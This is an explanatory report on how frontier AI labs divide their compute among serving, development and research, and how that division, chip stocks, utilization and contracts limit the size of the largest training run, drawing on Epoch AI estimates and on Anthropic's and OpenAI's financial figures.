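# How AI labs divide their compute among training, inference and research, and how that limits the largest training run

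## What is being divided, and how it sets the size of a training run

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or divisions of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main physical resource is compute, which means both the chips a lab can use (capacity) and the operations those chips perform (work). OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. A lab uses the same stock of chips to serve customers and to make its next models, so its largest training run gets only part of the stock, usually for only part of the year.

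The chips that labs divide are AI accelerators, which *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes as particularly efficient at computations that can run in parallel. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network can run in parallel, so accelerators do it far faster than the conventional processor in a laptop. Accelerators are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, the standard high-end model of 2024. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also AI accelerators.

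A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind these chips perform. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. At 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits, an H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second (1e15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros).

### What a lab does with its chips

Serving means running finished models for outside users, whether they pay or not. It is one form of inference, the general term for running a model to produce output.

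Development compute is all the compute a lab uses to make models. The best-known part is the final training run, which produces a particular released model. It begins with pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training follows, and consists of fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Labs also use development compute for much other work before the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes so that another can train on it), tests of ideas before the lab commits to them, and models the lab trains but never releases.

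Labs also run their own models for their staff, for instance to write code or help with research. Dean also includes a small amount of compute for monitoring, where one model checks what others produce.

The phrase "training versus inference" blurs the distinction between developing models and serving customers, because development also involves inference. Generating synthetic data is inference, and so is much of reinforcement learning, since the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. A lab could therefore spend most of its chip time on inference but less than half on serving customers.

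These uses compete because the same chips can do nearly all of them. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customer demand exceeds what it has (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The chips can also switch jobs within a day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic trained on some of its million Trainium 2 chips in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers came back. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source for the same practice and gives lower cost as the reason.

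Some serving capacity is harder to move to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host the labs' models for their own cloud customers, and the lab may have no operational control over those chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models, reports in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that including or excluding these chips changes its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10 to 25%. Chips that a lab cannot reassign should not count as available for its next training run.

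### The run-size identity

The size of a run follows from five quantities:

$$C = N \times s \times P \times u \times T$$

Here $C$ is the run's size in FLOP, $N$ the number of chips the lab holds (in H100-equivalents), $s$ the momentary run share, $P$ the peak speed of one H100 in FLOP per second, $u$ utilization, and $T$ the duration in seconds. The equation is true by definition. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave it in January 2022 as training time × number of cores × peak speed × utilization rate. Replacing their number of cores with $N$ × $s$ shows how the run's size depends on the lab's total stock of chips and the share the run gets.

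"Chips held" means chips at the lab's disposal, rented or owned. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of any accelerator that has the same peak speed as one H100, so slower chips count for less. Epoch AI, for example, equates roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana with 470,000 H100-equivalents. Dean and many others mean 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's documentation compares chips by their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, about double its 16-bit speed. Both methods give the same count for any chip whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed matches the H100's. But $P$ must match the precision the run uses, because using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run overestimates the run's size by a factor of about two.

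H100-equivalents are also a better measure for training than for serving. When a model writes an answer word by word, how fast the chip can fetch data from memory often matters more than its peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab whose H100-equivalents grow 2.6-fold may therefore be able to serve far more than 2.6 times as much.

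The momentary run share is the fraction of the lab's chips assigned to the run while it is underway. If the lab trains in the evening and uses the same chips for inference during the day, the share must be averaged over the whole day, so a chip that trains for ten hours a day counts as 0.42 of a chip.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another over the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical of large distributed training runs; Sevilla and colleagues had recommended 30% for language models. The figure depends on the hardware and the kind of training. For Chinese labs using the H800, an Nvidia chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% in pretraining. They assume lower utilization in reinforcement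 learning, but the main text of their article gives 5 to 20% and the appendix 1 to 10%, which suggests that outsiders know little about this figure.

Epoch AI estimates the compute used in a small training run from the chip time that OpenAI published. OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia accelerator with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. Dean's example of a recent frontier run, 100,000 H100s for four months, gives about 3e26 FLOP, or about 37,000 times as much. He does not state the utilization next to that figure, but it must be near 30%, because the chips at full speed would have performed a little over 1e27 operations in four months.

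For most frontier models, nobody outside the lab knows the inputs this precisely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That implies a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, and calculating the training compute also requires a guess at utilization.

One can also reach $C$ from the other side, by counting what the model needs. For a language model of the usual type the rule is

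$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on, counted again each time the run goes over them. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, only the active ones count. A budget of 3e26 FLOP would pay for a model with a trillion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens. Where both are public, Epoch AI prefers this method, because it needs no guess about utilization.

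Forecasters care about the middle terms of the identity because total compute and the largest run can move in different directions. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* describes the compute in frontier training runs and the total capacity for research and development as together a crucial ingredient in better capabilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5 likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Extrapolating the size of the run from the number of chips would have given too high an estimate. The largest run can also grow when the total doesn't. With no new chips, a lab that doubles the momentary share and trains for five months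 instead of three gets a run 3.3 times larger. Epoch AI made a similar point about late 2025, when so much capacity had built up relative to run sizes that runs could grow quickly once a lab found a good use for it.

### Share of the moment and share of the year

People often state a lab's compute split as a yearly figure. The annual run share is the fraction of a lab's computing work over a year that goes into its largest final training run. It can be much smaller than the momentary share. Suppose a lab has a constant stock of chips, all working at the same rate throughout the year, and uses half of them for one three-month run. The momentary share during the run is 50%, but the annual run share is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%.

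Confusing the momentary share with the annual share leads to large errors. If a three-month run used 12.5% of the year's compute, entering 12.5% as $s$ with a duration of three months counts the run's short duration twice and gives a result four times too small. The calculation works with either the momentary share and the run's own duration, or the annual share and a full year.

When a lab's stock of chips is growing, the size of a run also depends on when it starts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that growth were smooth, the stock on 1 October would be 2.8 times the stock on 1 January, and a three-month run on half the chips would be 2.8 times as large if it started in October instead of January. The table shows how the annual share changes while the momentary share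 stays at half.

| Half the chips for three months | Run in first quarter | Run in last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stock constant | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Stock grows fourfold, run always has half | 6.9% | 19.5% |
| Stock grows fourfold, run keeps the chips it began with | 5.8% | 16.3% |

Real growth comes in steps, as data centers open, so these percentages only illustrate the effect. But an annual share doesn't show how willing a lab is to concentrate its chips. Shares of 6% and 19% may both come from a lab that gave half of the chips it had at the time to a run. The choice of twelve months also matters, because a run that straddles New Year will look small in either calendar year.

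### Dollars, chip-hours and FLOP

A share also needs a unit, and published figures use at least three. Company accounts are in dollars. A lab's scheduling software would record chip-hours (one chip for one hour, converted to H100-equivalents where the chips differ). The result of the identity is in FLOP. The three shares would agree only if every chip-hour cost the same and did the same amount of useful arithmetic.

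In the constant-stock example, the run uses 12.5% of the lab's chip-hours for the year. If the run reaches 40% utilization while everything else averages 20%, it accounts for 22% of the year's FLOP. If its chips cost $2 an hour under a long contract, while the rest average $3 because the lab bought some of them at short notice, it accounts for just under 9% of the year's compute spending. The run's share is two and a half times as large when measured in FLOP as when measured in dollars.

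The sizes of both gaps in this example are invented, but their directions are plausible. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, and they warn that their own percentages are shares of spending. If they are right about efficiency, the final run's share of development FLOP is higher than its share of development dollars. Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect because it lowers the utilization of the final run itself. On price, Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that short-term compute "typically carries a higher cost per unit".

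Denain and Wu convert a run's FLOP to dollars by dividing by the chip's peak speed, utilization and 3,600 seconds to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a price per chip-hour. They use prices from $1.50 to $3.00. That range alone makes the dollar cost uncertain by a factor of two, even if the run's size is known exactly, and utilization adds more uncertainty.

Comparisons between labs have the same problem, because the ratio of their spending may not match the ratio of their chips. Epoch AI notes in its documentation that Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's data-center power at the end of that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. The memo's figure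 was also one company's guess about a rival. Epoch AI does not settle which explanation is right.

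## Estimating how much compute a lab has

Few labs publish how many chips they use, so outsiders estimate the number from the power capacity of a lab's data centers, chip sales, contracts or the lab's spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX). The estimates cover all chips available to a lab, including any that are temporarily idle.

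### From gigawatts to chips

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed several years of capacity figures in units of electrical power. Its total rose from about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in December 2023 to 0.6 GW in December 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting these figures to chip counts requires knowing what kind of power OpenAI meant, which chips it had and how much power each one uses.

Data-center operators quote either IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that facility power is 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figure refers to IT power, because the technology industry usually quotes IT power and because treating the figure as facility power gives a surprisingly low count of just over a million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

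OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resemble what Nvidia sold that year, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This gives about 1.48 Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) for every newer Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates the power per chip by taking the chip's share of its server's power and adding 14% for other IT equipment.

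| | Hopper | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With 14% overhead | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 688 | 1,210 |

A group of 1.48 Hopper chips and one Blackwell chip draws about 4,240 W and is as fast as 4.01 H100s. Dividing OpenAI's capacity by the power of one such group, and multiplying by the group's speed, gives

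$$\frac{1.9 \times 10^9\ \text{W}}{4{,}240\ \text{W}} \times 4.01 \approx 1.8\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 1.74 million. The shortcut's estimate is probably a little high because it leaves out OpenAI's older A100 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt.

The 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI rounded its power figures to the nearest 0.1 GW and may have meant facility power, and the 14% overhead could be anything from zero to 35%. The estimate also depends heavily on the chip mix, because a megawatt of Blackwell chips provides about 1.8 times as much compute as a megawatt of Hopper chips. The changing mix is also why OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power. Epoch AI's estimates rise from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase,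 while power grew about 9.5-fold.

The best figure for Anthropic's power comes from the OpenAI memo, written by a competitor, which put it at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of that power, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs made up the rest, at 977. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The assumed mix matters less here, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. Amazon's sites offer a partial check on the memo. The Indiana campus and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also uses together held 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

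### From spending to chips

Where a lab rents its chips, its spending gives another estimate:

$$N = \frac{\text{spending per year}}{\text{price per chip-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent-hour, $2.5 billion pays for about 146,000 H100-equivalents. But that is the average for 2024, and Anthropic's spending was rising fast. Epoch AI fits a growth curve to the two annual totals and estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year by the end of 2024. That gives a year-end stock of 209,000, which is 43% higher than the average.

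Anthropic has since given investors a somewhat higher figure of $7.3 billion for its computing spending in 2025. The figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The difference is well within the 20% error that Epoch AI allowed for.

For OpenAI, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power method. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is evidence for both estimates. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly.

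The least reliable input to the spending method is the hourly price of a chip. Epoch AI's inputs range from $1.20 for Meta's long contracts in 2025 to $2.50 for Anthropic in 2024, and some deals fall well outside that range. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of the neighboring Colossus 2. At $2 an hour, $15 billion would rent about 856,000 H100-equivalents for a year, while Colossus 1 holds about 280,000. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. If so, an outsider who applied the usual price would greatly overestimate how many chips Anthropic is renting.

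### Labs inside larger companies

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch AI starts from what they have bought. It estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of them TPUs. Only about 3.42 million were running, because new chips take time to install and Google had bought many recently.

It is harder to estimate how many of those chips served Google DeepMind. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes both chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of Google's total, equivalent to 1.58 million H100s.

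Epoch AI acknowledges that these two percentages involve significant guesswork. Some support comes from the spending of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with half going to Cloud, because only about 10% would be left to run Gemini for consumers and AI for Google's other products.

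Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running. Many of them powered recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of the total to Meta Superintelligence Labs and adds a small amount of rented capacity, for an estimate of 996,000. The evidence for the split is thin, mainly a SemiAnalysis estimate and analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range "vibe-sy". If the lab's share were one-third instead of one-half, the estimate would fall below 700,000.

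Epoch AI could estimate SpaceXAI's compute mostly by counting chips, because SpaceXAI has stated how many it installed at each Colossus site. The table gives the estimates for all five labs at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Lab | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
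| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at its sites |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. The SpaceXAI figure comes from Epoch AI's announcement. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000, which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of another block of chips at Colossus 2 was already running.

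### The labs' share of the world's compute

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%, and all five labs probably used less than half. Much of the rest presumably went to recommender systems, smaller AI companies, and models for images, biology and robotics.

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the world's chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The September medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is somewhat too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The claim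 that the five labs have less than half of the world's chips is safer for chips sold than for chips running.

### Which chips to count

A lab's largest training run depends on the chips it can assign to training, whoever owns them. Counting only the chips a lab owns would leave OpenAI and Anthropic with almost none. Counting every chip a parent company owns would credit Google DeepMind with chips that Google rents to Anthropic, and would count those chips twice if Anthropic's total also included them. When SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, it transferred the use of about 280,000 H100-equivalents from one lab to another without adding any chips.

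Another problem is that Epoch AI counts the chips cloud companies use to serve a lab's models differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models, and including them would raise it by up to about 25%. The Anthropic figure includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them.

Anthropic reportedly paid cloud partners $360 million as their share of revenue in 2025. From that figure, Epoch AI estimates that sales through those partners were roughly $1 billion and that the chips used for those sales made up about 10% of Anthropic's total compute. Without those chips, Anthropic would have had about 1.07 million H100-equivalents, so the table slightly understates OpenAI's lead in compute that the labs could reassign.

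The date of the stock estimate matters more than either of these adjustments. If OpenAI's stock grew smoothly from 386,000 to 1.74 million during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. That average is the right denominator for a training run's share of the year's compute. For the share of compute a run used while it was under way, the denominator is the stock at that time, which in early 2025 could have been less than a third of the year-end number.

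### Why contracts are not capacity

The largest numbers in news about AI compute usually describe chips that a lab will receive later. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* (2026) lists OpenAI's announced deals with Nvidia for at least 10 GW, Broadcom for 10 GW, AMD for up to 6 GW and Oracle for 4.5 GW. These add up to about 30 GW, or 16 times what OpenAI had in operation at the end of 2025.

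Anthropic's public prospectus of October 2026 shows the gap in more detail. It describes the following deals, as Tom's Hardware summarized them.

| Partner | Amount | Period and delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimated) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
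| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; full capacity expected December 2026 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033; billed as Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

Anthropic's IPO filing leaves the total of its computing commitments blank, but Tom's Hardware puts it between $782 billion and $807 billion. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would take more than 40 years to spend the committed amount. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects some of the spending to fall between 2031 and 2045.

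Published totals differ because they cover different dates and kinds of commitment. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) drew on an earlier, confidential draft, in which about 80% of the money was under commitments that Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. A firm commitment to pay does not mean that the chips are already running. Conversely, the SpaceXAI deal brings a great deal of capacity in 2026, even though Anthropic can leave it at 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

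The dollar amounts also can't be converted reliably into power, because contracts differ in length, and some cover complete cloud services while others cover only chips or only buildings. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) reports about 350 megawatts for $35 billion from Lambda and about 460 megawatts for $45 billion from Nscale, or roughly $100 million per megawatt. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) cites The Information's count of 14.8 gigawatts for $517 billion, or about $35 million per megawatt.

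Adding up gigawatts from separate deals can count the same capacity twice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one loan for more than 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic, and separate loans for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity to house Anthropic's TPUs. Together these come to more than 2.4 GW, but the data centers can power only 1.43 GW of chips. Lenders are releasing the money for the TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. OpenAI's deals also overlap. Its contract with the cloud company TensorWave for 457 MW of AMD chips, reported in ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* (2026), is part of its previously announced alliance with AMD. OpenAI gets its first access to those chips in the first half of 2027.

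Delivery dates are the most useful information in a compute contract. The Associated Press (2025), in *Anthropic inks multibillion-dollar deal with Google for AI chips*, reported that Anthropic expected well over a gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts, which it expects to start arriving in 2027. Tom's Hardware put that expansion at 3.5 GW and noted that it depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. An estimate for late 2026 should include only the part of the first deal's capacity that had arrived by then, and should exclude the 3.5 GW.

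### Capacity in late 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimates for the end of 2026, but Anthropic's accounts can be used to roughly estimate its compute in the middle of the year. Anthropic records the cost of purchased compute as the capacity becomes available, so its expenses track the number of chips in operation much more closely than its commitments do. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), citing Fortune, reports compute expenses of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, that pays for 1.0 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

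Hardware evidence favors the top of that range. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 to Anthropic's stock, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 in the first half of the year. Adding both to the median estimate for the end of 2025 gives 1.67 million, not counting any new TPUs. That would take about 1.9 GW to run if the new chips are as efficient as Anthropic's 2025 chips.

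Forecasts for December are much higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on The Information, shows Anthropic going from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026. Third-party forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave both Anthropic and OpenAI 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, which makes a tripling of its capacity plausible. To meet these forecasts, Anthropic would have to add about 3 GW in six months. Much of that could come from Google's gigawatt, the gigawatt of Trainium that Amazon aimed to bring online during 2026, and the SpaceXAI capacity due by December, if all three arrive on time.

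SpaceX's capacity is better documented, but less of it is available to its own lab. *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a company filing that lists 1.4 GW of installed chips at the end of June, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after it rented out Colossus 1.

Colossus 2 alone had 550,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, by 25 September, according to a post by Elon Musk that Heffernan quotes. But Google was due to rent about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October, and Anthropic's monthly payments were set to rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion by December. SpaceXAI's stock of compute could therefore shrink while SpaceX's fleet grows.

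If Anthropic reaches 5 GW in December, a training run that began in July would have started when the company had about 40% of that power. Its share of the December compute would have been even smaller if the new chips are more efficient.

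## Separating serving from development in company accounts

An estimate of a lab's total compute includes the chips that serve customers, so the next step is to subtract them. No frontier lab publishes how many chip-hours go to each use. But the accounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and two smaller labs have been published or leaked, and they break down spending by purpose. Renting chips is these companies' largest cost, so the accounts are the best available evidence of how they divide their compute.

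### Which line each use of compute falls under

An income statement divides operating costs into a few lines. Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering the product to paying customers. Research and development (R&D) covers developing new products. Sales and marketing covers finding customers, and general and administrative costs cover the remaining overhead.

Anthropic's compute costs appear under cost of revenue, R&D, and sales and marketing. According to Tom's Hardware, cost of revenue is the inference cost of running Claude for paying customers. R&D is mostly compute for training and research, but also includes the use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff. Sales and marketing includes fees for the cloud companies that resell Claude.

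Anthropic appears to book the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts sales and marketing expenses at $120 million in the first half of 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access could have cost at most $119 million in those months.

The cost of training a model counts as R&D even if the model starts earning money within weeks. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic’s S-1*, objects that this makes the gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) look too high, because Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to keep its sales. Over 80% of its revenue in the three months to September 2026 came from models released in the six months to September. The objection is fair from an investor's point of view, but the convention is convenient for working out how chips are divided, because cost of revenue and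 R&D roughly match serving models and developing them.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, reports the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure, and its cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest of the breakdown. The prospectus is preliminary, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the information may change.

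| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

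The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because both of those rows are upper limits. Tom's Hardware used the most that free access could have cost, and cost of revenue is an upper limit on compute for paying customers, presumably because it can include other expenses, such as payment processing and customer support. So in the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending went to development and internal use, and at most 34% went to serving outside users. A year earlier, the shares were at least 51% and at most 49%.

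The ceiling on free access is probably much too high. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) breaks down the sales and marketing line, which came to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. Growth in fees to cloud resellers accounts for $2.7 billion of that, leaving about $470 million for everything else, including free users. Growth in marketing and advertising accounts for another $273 million, which lowers the ceiling to about $200 million unless Anthropic counts free use as marketing. These lower ceilings would raise the minimum for development and internal use from 66% to between 68% and 71%.

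Most of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending went to development. The company spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. About $1.4 billion of the increase went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at most about $0.6 billion went to serving free users. That leaves at least roughly $4.6 billion for training, research and internal use.

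The share for serving fell even though revenue grew 14-fold and, according to Anthropic, demand exceeded its compute throughout. Spending on serving grew only 2.3-fold, which Tom's Hardware attributes to scarce supply as well as better efficiency. The 27% that went to paying customers is therefore what Anthropic allotted to them, and it might have allotted more if it had had more chips.

An estimate based on the income statement alone, without the total for compute, would overstate development's share of compute. OnlyCFO calculates that moving half of R&D into cost of revenue would cut the gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55.5%. That implies R&D costs of roughly $9.7 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion was compute. Comparing all of R&D with all of cost of revenue would put development at 80% of the two combined. This is too high because R&D also includes researchers'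 pay, while cost of revenue includes relatively little pay.

### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November to add figures for July to September. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.9 billion for the quarter, more than in the whole first half. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts these expenses at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses. Anthropic has evidently revised the prospectus again, because Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, compared with $895.4 billion in the November amendment.

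Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending for the quarter, on capacity bought at short notice. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year commitments (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

That makes it risky to assume the first half's split still held. If serving still cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, the quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue required $2.5 billion of compute, or 25% of the total. But if Anthropic rented the short-term chips for its customers and charged all of them to cost of revenue, serving paying customers would account for at least half. The share is probably nearer 25%, because Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and has no obvious reason to charge the expensive chips to one use. Anthropic told investors to expect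 more short-term compute in the near term, so how it charges these chips will matter more in later quarters.

Fast growth also weights annual splits toward the later months of the year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. If spending grows smoothly at fourfold a year, two-thirds of a year's total falls in the second half.

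### OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute and $2 billion on serving in 2024, or 71% and 29%. We can now check this estimate against audited accounts. Zitron published figures from leaked financial statements for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them independently. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not filed its statements publicly, so these figures come from press reports.

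In 2024 OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D, and its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion. Epoch AI's estimates are below those totals, leaving room for pay and other expenses. The 2025 accounts also state how much of each total OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Whole line | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's part of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
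| Cost of revenue | $7.50 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
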